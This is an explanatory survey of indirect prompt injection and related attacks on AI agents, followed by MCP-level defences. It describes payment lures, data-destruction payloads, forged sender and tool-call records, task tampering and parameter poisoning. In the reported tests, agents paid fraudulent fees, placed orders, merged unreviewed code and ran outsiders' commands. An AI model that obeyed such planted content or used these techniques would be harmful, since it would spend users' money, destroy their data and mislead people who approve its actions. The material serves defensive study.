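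The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The researchers searched those services specifically for injected text, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common it is.

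Site operators wrote 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders post on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions. Most of the injected text was therefore written by site operators for visiting machines, and much of it was defensive. The next table shows the apparent purposes of all 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one.

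| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Redirect the system for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The most common template was a request for random numbers. Text meant to detect AI visitors was often an instruction to include a particular word in a form, so that the site could spot automated applicants or accounts. Attempts at promotion were rarer and included 48 injections in favour of a job candidate.

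Google found a similar mixture in its own scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent, then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to favour one business over others, and notices telling bots to stay away. One site sent AI visitors to a page of text that never finished loading. Some authors only wanted assistants to add useful context to their summaries.

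The scan also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google thought most of the people who wrote these were experimenting or joking, and saw little sign of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published.

Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google counted injected text on websites and did not measure whether agents obeyed it. It published no absolute counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Monthly editions of the web archive it searched vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size. The archive leaves out most social media, where others have found injections.

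Human visitors would miss much of this text. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. More than half of all the injections they found were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of the page. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 37.8% of the injections its systems had detected were visible on the page, though sometimes in a footer that few people read. The two groups collected their pages differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

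### Unit 42's twelve cases

Unit 42 described twelve cases from live websites. Four tried to make an agent spend money, whether on a subscription, a donation, running shoes or a $5,000 transfer. Two tried to make it destroy data, and one of those also tried to crash the machine. One promoted a site posing as a well-known betting company, and another asked for a company's contact details. The other four sought a favourable hiring decision, a positive spa review, irrelevant output and one word repeated five million times.

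Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). Unit 42 does not report how many pages these percentages are based on. It grades severity by what the injected text is meant to achieve, so a one-line request to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Google's researchers would probably have classed some of the same pages as pranks.

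The most elaborate page that Unit 42 found was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", which it first reported in December 2025. The page used different methods to hide 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this type of attack fooling an advertising checker in actual use.

In tests, most models did not follow instructions injected into web pages, but security companies sometimes write as if finding injected text were the same as finding a successful attack. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which reports finds by the company Forcepoint, states that an agent reading a page with injected text carries out the instructions as legitimate commands. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models that received the page as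 plain text followed up to 8% of the injections. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Those rates apply to summaries and to the fairly crude injections now on the web. The search was also more likely to find crude injections, because it used a list of familiar phrases and would miss any injection that avoided them.

### Payment lures

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, examines attempts that were more carefully targeted. One website posed as documentation for a Python package. It used hidden text and machine-readable labels to tell visiting agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error, and to give them a payment link. A programmer's agent might plausibly buy such a licence as part of its job. The page also showed payment options to human visitors.

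Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories on GitHub, each leading to a similar website. According to SC Media, other sites in the group asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. One of the addresses on Zscaler's list is the running-shoe site from Unit 42's twelve cases, so adding the companies' cases together would count it twice.

To test the lure, Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, which made payment as easy as possible, and no real money was involved.

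A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the official address. All 26 models rejected the fake when they had the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that checks a claim against a known reference is therefore harder to fool in this way.

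Zscaler doesn't show that any agent outside its laboratory lost money. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, but Zscaler's evidence doesn't support that claim. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated.

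### Counting prompts instead of pages

Check Point Research measured traffic to AI systems. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May. A prompt here is text on its way to a model, so the figure is closer to actual use than a count of web pages.

However, the figure isn't a count of indirect injections. Check Point Research treats length as a clue because text hidden in documents or aimed at agents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat, but some of the long payloads may have come from users. The figure also counts detections whether or not the model followed the payload's instructions.

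### When a service provider writes the injection

Many site operators who address AI visitors want to keep them out, but a company that sells something may want to influence an agent acting for a customer. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues examined this in detail with an experiment that raised simulated users' approval of a provider's offering. The provider's text included explicit instructions for the assistant to favour that offering. Providers might also mislead an agent without any instructions, for example by choosing facts selectively.

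Each scenario had three options, and the provider's option always met the user's basic requirements. Wang and colleagues made it stronger than the alternatives in a third of the scenarios, roughly competitive in another third, and weaker on quality and cost in the rest. They counted a success only when the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option, not when it just showed interest. The approval rate rose in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user.

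The researchers also replayed proposals with some parts changed and found that correctly connecting the offering to the user's circumstances mattered more than adding detail. In longer conversations, the assistant adapted its argument when the user objected, and the provider's goal continued to shape its replies even when the user never agreed. A real customer would find this influence hard to notice, because the recommendation is relevant and the reasons for it can be true.

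In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's official command-line program returned text that the provider had injected into its results, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A developer was using an agent with the program, which lets customers manage their rented computers and databases. After about an hour of normal use, some requests returned a long block of English text instead of the expected answer. The text contained a request for the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which were needed for the developer's requests.

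Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text and described the responses as a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests from an agent. But the developer could get the same response with a single request if the request carried the official program's identifying label. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so checking the sender's identity would not have protected the agent.

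The company promised to stop returning such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use. The developer's agent supplied none of the requested information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had supplied any. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

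## Payloads that mislead an agent without giving it an instruction

The text that Alibaba Cloud's program returned contained a request, which a filter or a careful reader could have recognised. An attacker can instead write a payload that contains only false information. If the agent accepts that information as fact, it can harm its user while doing the job the user gave it.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to pay this month's invoice from a regular supplier. A stranger can divert the money without telling the assistant to send it, if the assistant mistakes the stranger's message for one from the supplier or accepts a false claim that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant then uses the correct tool to make the payment the user asked for, but sends it to the stranger's account.

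### Forged records

Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) that an outsider can forge a message's apparent sender without tampering with the mail system. They divide what an agent reads into trusted and untrusted data. Tools and the agent's own software generate the trusted data, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to each message. Outsiders can write the untrusted data, such as the subject line and body. In agent data injection, the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data.

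Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the text that the attacker adds to *U*. Ordinary instruction injection and agent data injection then differ in where the model behaves as if *A* had been:

instruction injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

agent data injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The attack works because tools pass records to the model as text, with punctuation marking where each field ends. A conventional program reads that punctuation by fixed rules, but a model infers the structure from how the text looks, so it may interpret one email with a strange body as two emails. An SQL injection has to match the database's syntax exactly, whereas a rough imitation of the format was often enough here.

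Choi and colleagues imitated both records of the agent's earlier steps and security-relevant metadata, such as identifiers and authors' names. They demonstrated the attack on products from several companies.

| What the attacker imitated | Products | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier of a button on a web page | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Clicked a button the attacker had chosen, such as one that places an order |
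| The author of a comment on a software issue | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Ran an outsider's command as if a project maintainer had recommended it |
| The record of a completed tool call | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Merged malicious code without having looked at it |
| The sender of an email | ChatGPT, Claude | Named the wrong person as the sender |

The users in these demonstrations took sensible precautions. One told the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, and another told it to review a code change before merging it. The forged records led the agent to treat those conditions as met.

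Asking the user for approval didn't help much either. The coding agents asked before running a command, but their explanations repeated the forged facts. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but didn't show which button.

In a later post, *Agent Data Injection*, Choi reports that the attack on web agents still works with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. A blog article by the security company FPT IS, also titled *Agent Data Injection*, describes that test. The user approved a plan before the agent had read the page, so the plan listed only harmless steps. The model detected the trick only after it had placed the order.

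According to FPT IS, the researchers reported their findings to the developers in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirmed that the attacks were valid, while Nanobrowser did not respond. Choi told The Hacker News in July that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix. FPT IS knew of no use of the attack outside research.

### How often the forgeries worked

Choi and colleagues measured the weakness on its own by giving six models 157 test cases with simple questions about a record, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's false value.

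For records in JSON, a common text format for structured data, the success rate ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. It varied far more for web pages, from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Part of the difference may arise because tools that produce JSON mark any punctuation inside a field as plain text, while the web agents did not.

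OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser resisted the attack because it labels the parts of a page with unpredictable random codes. When the researchers gave the six models similar codes, the attack's success rate fell to at most 3.0% for JSON and to zero for web pages, provided the attacker hadn't guessed the code. Stripping punctuation from untrusted text also stopped most attacks, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed to answer ordinary questions.

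The researchers then tested whole GPT-5.2 agents on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Without any added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. The model had evidently learned to ignore injected instructions but not to check whether data had been forged.

Defences built to catch instructions did little to stop data injections. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that searches incoming text for injections, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. Another defence uses a second model to judge whether each action fits the user's request. Against this defence, 45.4% of the data injections still succeeded because the actions fit the request. The defence referred 14 attacks to a person for review but gave the right reason for only one.

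Random codes on field names cut the success rate to 28.7%. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent had to process as a whole, such as a transaction in a history it was adding up. Only the strict version of CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from and restricts how it can be used based on that, stopped every attack, but the agent then completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

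### Tampering with the task

A false statement can also mislead an agent that reads every record correctly. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (Amazon, November 2026), Zhang, Bertran and colleagues studied attackers with a legitimate role in the user's work, such as vendors, buyers and contributors to a software project. In what they call task tampering, the attacker corrupts the result of a job the agent is already doing, for instance by changing an amount, an access level or the text of a reply.

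Their benchmark has 90 cases: 28 in an office, 31 in a software project and 31 in an online marketplace. In each case, the user specifies which record or procedure settles the point the attacker wants to change. In one marketplace case, the agent has to resolve a dispute over a damaged item, and the user says the platform's order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the amount in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99.

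Within each case, the researchers kept the task and the harmful outcome the same and varied which of the agent's beliefs the attacker's text targeted. They made 1,343 attacks on a single belief, plus one attack per case that combined several, and tested them on DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the average success rates of the single-belief attacks, with no defence and with a filter that removes suspected injections before the agent reads them.

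| Belief the text targets | Subject of the false statement in the refund case | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | What the agent should pay | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | The platform's refund policy | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | What a smaller refund would lead to | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | Which amounts the system accepts | 19.0% | 3.9% |
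| The meaning of a value | What the recorded amount covers | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current situation | How much the platform has authorised | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter stopped most attacks on the goal, which are the closest to an ordinary injected instruction. It did much worse against false statements about the current situation or the meaning of a value, which read like the rest of the evidence. In the two models the researchers examined closely, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26% to 34% of the false statements. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector.

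Limiting which tools the agent may use, and with what values, had even less effect. A defence called Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy written for the task, lowered the overall attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The corrupted calls used tools that the task needed, and the correct values often weren't known until the agent had read the records. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 95.3% to 74.9%.

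Even without a defence, most of these attacks failed. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly rejected a false statement, they cited the source named by the user about 99% of the time. In everyday use, people rarely specify which record to rely on for which question, so an agent may do worse. False statements can also get into an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from Forcepoint in which an agent still trusts a false statement weeks later.

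### Tracing each value to its source

When neither the wording nor the choice of tool reveals an attack, a defence has to examine the values in the tool call. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also from November, proposes a way to do this for parameter poisoning, in which the agent picks the right tool but an attacker supplies one of its parameters, such as a recipient or an amount.

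Their defence, AuthorityFlow, checks each call before it runs. For the supplier's invoice, it would work roughly as follows.

1. It divides the tool results into passages according to where they came from and who can change them. Using the user's request and the tools' documentation, it decides which passages may settle which facts. The stored record of the supplier's bank details may determine the account number, but the text of an incoming email may not, even if the email describes itself as official. AuthorityFlow then freezes these decisions so that later text can't alter them.
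2. When the agent proposes a payment, AuthorityFlow traces each value back to the passages behind it, including any intermediate facts. If the user had asked to pay whichever supplier was cheapest, for example, the account number would also depend on the prices.
3. For every fact in that chain, it checks whether the passage supports the fact and whether the passage has the authority to settle it. If either check fails, AuthorityFlow blocks the payment.

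An email's authority depends on the task. The same email might properly determine the payment if the user asked the assistant to pay whatever amount is on the invoice.

The researchers tested AuthorityFlow on 144 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair have the same user task, but only one contains the attacker's text. With the open model Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate from 93.1% to 9.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.3% to 82.6%. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 57.6% to 5.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.9% to 73.6%.

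However, blocking a bad payment still leaves the supplier unpaid. Under attack, the Qwen agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.1% of its tasks. Adding a step that proposes a corrected value and puts it through the same checks raised that to 58.3%.

Removing parts of AuthorityFlow showed why it needs both checks. Without the check on authority, 62.5% of the attacks succeeded, because a false email can support a false account number. When the researchers removed the part that adapts authority to the task, security barely changed, but the agent completed only 59.7% of ordinary tasks.

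AuthorityFlow's main weakness is that a language model does much of the tracing and checking. With Llama 3.3 70B in that role instead of Qwen, 24.3% of the attacks succeeded. The checking model also has to read the attacker's text, so it might mistake a forged record for a real one. Wang and colleagues tested the system on a fixed set of attacks and acknowledge that the checker needs to withstand more sophisticated ones.

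All three papers imply that defenders need software that tracks the origin of each value, since a filter that looks for instructions may find none. The tracking also has to be complete. In tests by Choi and colleagues, a less strict version of CaMeL let through 23.1% of the attacks, partly because a bug dropped the labels when a model extracted values from tool results.

Complete tracking still makes agents less useful. In the three papers' main tests, the most secure version of CaMeL that each tried limited attack success rates to between 0% and 2.1%, but the agents completed only 13% to 44% of ordinary tasks. With AuthorityFlow, the risk is somewhat higher, but the agent remains useful.

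### Fraud, misinformation and the name

Knowing where a value came from doesn't help if the proper source is lying. Zhang and colleagues use this limit to distinguish prompt injection from misinformation. They count content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer's inflated refund claim qualifies, because the order record determines the amount. But if the user only wants to know why the buyer is asking for a refund, the buyer is the right source, and a false story about damage is misinformation, which the agent would need independent evidence to catch.

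This distinction is clearest when the user has said which source should determine the decision, as in all 90 benchmark cases. Even then, two people reviewing the 111 candidate cases agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether the request settled the decision and the attack contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues accept that a source can exceed its authority when the user has set no explicit limit, but they left such cases out of the benchmark because an agent may have no way to verify the context when it has to decide.

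Much task tampering would be ordinary fraud if a person were doing the agent's job. A clerk can also fall for an invented refund policy or a false notice of new bank details. Businesses protect themselves by checking such claims against their own records, and agents need to do the same. A forged record inside an email is different, because a person looking at the mailbox would see that it was just odd text in a single message. Better software could prevent that deception without checking whether the email's claims are true.

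The terminology is unsettled even for false data. Choi and colleagues note that another group uses "data injection" for invented work experience hidden in CVs to sway automated screening. In that attack, the model correctly treats the text as the applicant's own claim and believes it, so the attack is closer to lying on a CV than to forging a record.

Researchers also disagree about whether an attack without instructions is prompt injection at all. *PIPETTE* (November 2026) defines indirect injection as text that instructs an agent to do a task other than the user's. Khodayari and colleagues also define it by embedded instructions, though they note that malicious content can falsify information. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang and colleagues emphasise the source's lack of authority but still require an instruction. The attacks in *Mind the Web* (2025) are borderline because they present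 instructions as helpful guidance for the user's own task.

Choi and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, don't require a prompt injection to contain an instruction, because the attacker can write in the same places and get the same results without one. The term "injection" suits forged records well because, as in SQL injection, the attacker's text escapes from its field and changes how the system reads everything around it. The term suits task tampering less well, because a false statement about a refund, for example, stays within its field and the agent gives it too much weight.

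The narrow definition makes testing simpler, since an evaluator only has to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's separate task. But by that measure the GPT-5.2 agent would have seemed almost perfectly safe, with 0.2% of attacks succeeding, even though nearly half of the forged records misled it.

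## Protocol defences between an agent and its tools

A model can easily misidentify the source of text, so some defences are built into the software that carries text between the tools and the model. That software can label the text, compare it with an earlier version or block it. For many agents, this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

### How MCP works

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol connects a host to one or more servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a separate program, on the user's computer or elsewhere, that offers tools and data, such as access to a mailbox. Inside the host, a component called a client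 handles each server connection.

For the mail assistant, a request would go through these steps:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, together with the user's request.
3. The model writes a tool call, and the client sends it to the server.
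4. The server carries out the call and returns a result, such as the text of the new messages.
5. The host adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next step.

The server's text enters the model's context at steps 2 and 5. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) uses the term "line jumping" for attacks that enter at step 2, such as tool poisoning. These attacks take effect before there is a tool call for the user to approve. At step 5, the text may come from anyone who can write to the mailbox.

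These two entry points need different defences. A tool description usually stays the same between software updates, so a person can read and approve it once, but nobody can approve every incoming email in advance.

### Annotations on tools

Since March 2025, a server has been able to annotate its tool definitions with a display title and four yes-or-no hints about what each tool does. The last column shows how an honest developer might fill in these annotations for a tool that sends email.

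| Hint | Meaning | Default | Sending email |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Yes | No, it only adds a message |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | No, it sends a second copy |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Yes |

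If a developer adds no annotations to a tool, clients should assume by default that it might delete data and contact outsiders.

A client can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), VS Code Copilot runs tools marked as read-only without asking and asks before running any others. Claude Code runs several read-only tools at once but runs other tools one at a time, so that their changes don't conflict.

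However, nothing in MCP checks whether an annotation is true. A malicious developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relied on the annotation would skip the confirmation. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog recounts the designers' debate over this problem. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who had proposed the annotations, thought clients should ignore those from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling the annotations hints and requiring clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server the client has chosen to trust.

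Many servers still ship without annotations, and many clients don't apply the cautious defaults. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, but only about 17% of its users turn it on.

Even accurate hints miss much of the danger, because they describe one tool at a time. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone, but riskier when the same agent also has a tool that sends data out. `openWorldHint` also doesn't distinguish between reading strangers' text and sending information to strangers, which are separate risks. The hints don't help the model resist injected text; at most, they prompt the host to be more careful.

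### Labels on results

In Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI propose labelling the data that a tool returns, as well as the tool itself. According to *SEP-1862*, which Morrow wrote as SamMorrowDrums (2025), the labels mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and record where the data came from. A search that returns both public and private items can label each one separately.

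SEP-1913 also lets a client attach labels to its requests, so that the labels follow the data from one tool to the next. Dumbris describes three rules for combining labels: sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no label stays on once any result has turned it on, and the list of sources can only grow.

Suppose the mail assistant opens a stranger's message, which the server labels as open-world content. It then reads a salary file that another server labels as private and highly sensitive. The session keeps all these labels, even if the assistant next looks up a public holiday. When the model tries to email an outside address, the host can detect that the context combines private data with a stranger's text, and can block the email or ask the user. The drawback is that a long session accumulates restrictions, including ones that no longer matter to the task.

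As of December 2026, SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current specification dates from 28 July 2026. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, lists SEP-1913 as a draft and leaves open whether results should carry annotations. In late November, SEP-1913 was still not on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals.

The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals must be finished and merged about two and a half months earlier. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, doesn't list trust labels as a priority, and proposals outside its priorities wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard. SEP-1913 is therefore unlikely to be included in the March release. The maintainers are also considering dropping some existing labels, which show who content is for and how important it is, because few developers use them.

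According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July specification removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now has to carry its own information. For labels to spread from one call to the next, the host would have to store the accumulated labels and attach them to every call.

### Can anyone trust a server's labels?

The main objection to SEP-1913 is that, like the existing hints, it relies on the server's honesty. gyorgy argues in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that a developer who lies about a tool can also lie about its results. The labels let an honest server report more, but they don't reveal when a server is lying.

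Much injected text arrives through servers that are not malicious. When Invariant Labs planted injected text in a public GitHub issue, GitHub's server passed it on correctly. An attacker who wrote such an issue would not control a label that the server attached to it, so the host could apply its own policy to the label without relying on the model to detect the attack.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a working version of this idea that Microsoft and GitHub have built. This version puts labels in MCP's existing general metadata field, so it doesn't depend on SEP-1913. If a user turns the feature on, GitHub's server labels files and issues from public projects as public and untrusted, and those from private projects as private and trusted.

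GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for these labels. It combines the labels of everything the agent has read and checks them before each supported tool call. If the context contains both untrusted text and private data, a policy prevents the agent from posting to a public project. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, is not interrupted.

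Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails, including one from Priya with early sales figures and one from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Each email's label lists who may read it. A reply based on both emails may be read only by people on both lists. Here that is only Alex, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied without asking. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) study similar leaks in agents connected to several MCP servers, where individually harmless permissions can combine to let passwords and keys move from one place to another.

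The GitHub labels are fairly crude. A private project can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's complaint that an employee pasted into an issue, and the server would label that text as trusted. Copilot CLI's support covers only some of the tools on GitHub's server and no other servers. Microsoft doesn't report how often attacks succeed against the prototype.

To defend against a dishonest server, the host needs controls that don't depend on what the server reports. It can label everything from an unknown server as untrusted, run the server in a sandbox, or block its access to the network.

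### Pinning and signing descriptions

Labels on results don't protect against tool poisoning, because the injected text is in the tool's description. In July 2025 Trail of Bits released a test version of mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the host and a server and pins descriptions. It works as follows:

1. When the user adds a server, the program blocks all of its tools and withholds their descriptions from the model.
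2. The user reads the server's general instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their inputs. If the user approves them, the program saves a copy.
3. Each time the host connects, the program compares the server's current text with that copy.
4. If a tool is new or its description or inputs have changed, the program blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the general instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.

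Pinning keeps new text from entering a tool's description unnoticed after approval, which stops a developer from publishing a harmless tool and poisoning it later. But it depends on the user noticing anything wrong at the start and on careful review of each update, and some servers change often. Trail of Bits warns that users may stop reading the update notices, and suggests having security staff review frequently updated servers for the whole organisation.

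The program can also pass tool results through a separate filter for injected text. If the filter flags a result, the program withholds it and sends the model an error message instead. The user can then check the result and release it. The program doesn't have access to the user's conversation with the agent, so it can't check whether a tool call fits the user's request.

Signed tool definitions would let a client check who issued a tool's description and whether anyone has altered it since. The proposed Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) would add these signatures to MCP. Trail of Bits thinks ETDI could be more durable than its own program, but ETDI would require developers to update their software and manage signing keys. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a layer around MCP's existing messages that signs every message as well as the tool definitions.

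A signature can expose an impostor or a tool description that someone changed on the way to the user, but the signature will be valid if the developer wrote the poisoned description.

### Gateways and SAMOS

A gateway extends this approach to all of an agent's traffic. The host connects to the gateway instead of directly to the servers, and the gateway can inspect, change or block each call and result. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, covers intercepting tool calls, scanning results and detecting changes in tool definitions. A gateway can also make up for missing annotations by observing what a tool does, as Dumbris points out in a post promoting one such product.

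So far each gateway has its own design. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* sets up a working group to standardise the points at which such software can intervene, but its proposal is still a draft. Degiorgio, an engineer at Bloomberg, cites the company's use of interceptors in its own agents to argue for a standard.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that enforces information-flow rules, which restrict where data may go according to its labels. Each tool is labelled high or low for the confidentiality of what it reads and, separately, for the confidentiality of where it writes. Optional labels list the network addresses, files and programs the tool needs. The tool's developer or the organisation that deploys it supplies the labels.

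SAMOS also keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each tool call. Ntousakis tested it on the GitHub attack:

1. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues in a public project. The agent retrieves them, and SAMOS records that the session contains low-confidentiality material.
2. One issue contains injected text, and the agent follows it by trying to open the user's private project.
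3. The private project has a high confidentiality level. SAMOS's policy doesn't allow a session that contains public material to read it, so the gateway blocks the call.

The private data never reaches the model, so the agent can't publish it. Ntousakis reports that SAMOS stopped the attack and preserved the server's normal functions. This is the thesis's only test, and it doesn't measure an attack success rate or the share of ordinary tasks an agent can complete behind the gateway.

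The rule would also block some legitimate work. A programmer might want the agent to read related private code while fixing a public bug, and SAMOS would block that read. Microsoft's policy would allow the read and stop the agent only when it tried to post publicly. Ntousakis suggests that a future version could use separate agents and sessions for material with different levels of confidentiality.

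Labelling whole tools is also difficult because a single tool can handle both public and private data, as GitHub's file-reading tool does. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return a label with each result, much as SEP-1913 proposes, or that the developer could split it into a public tool and a private tool. After a split, the model would have to choose the right tool.

A mailbox is harder to split because it holds both the stranger's message and the user's private mail. A gateway could stop the assistant from sending anything outside after it has read the mailbox. That would keep the summary from the stranger, but it would also prevent ordinary replies to customers.

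SAMOS assumes that the tools are trustworthy. For tools that might not be, Ntousakis recommends running each one in a container with only the access it needs. A tool that adds numbers, for instance, needs neither files nor a network connection. SAMOS starts a new session whenever a client connects to a server. Since MCP no longer has sessions, a gateway needs another way to work out which calls belong together.

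### An analysis of the MCP specification

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, examined MCP's first specification, from late 2024, and named three weaknesses in its design:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server that initially offers only data can later make other kinds of request.
- A feature called sampling lets a server ask the host's model to answer a prompt, and the server can present that prompt as the user's. None of the three host applications that the researchers examined showed users the difference.
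- MCP sets no boundaries between servers. A result from one server can cause the agent to misuse another, because both servers' text ends up in the same context.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave agents the same tools through direct function calls and through MCP, then repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. The table shows the attack success rates.

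| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text in data from a server | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

When the attacker controlled one server, the success rate rose from 47.8% when it was the only server to 78.3% when there were five. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

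AttestMCP requires each server to have a certificate that lists its capabilities. Every message carries a code that proves which server sent it, along with a timestamp and a one-time number so that nobody can resend it later. AttestMCP also labels each sampling request with the server it came from, and asks the user before data moves from one server to another. These measures added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the result of the certificate check.

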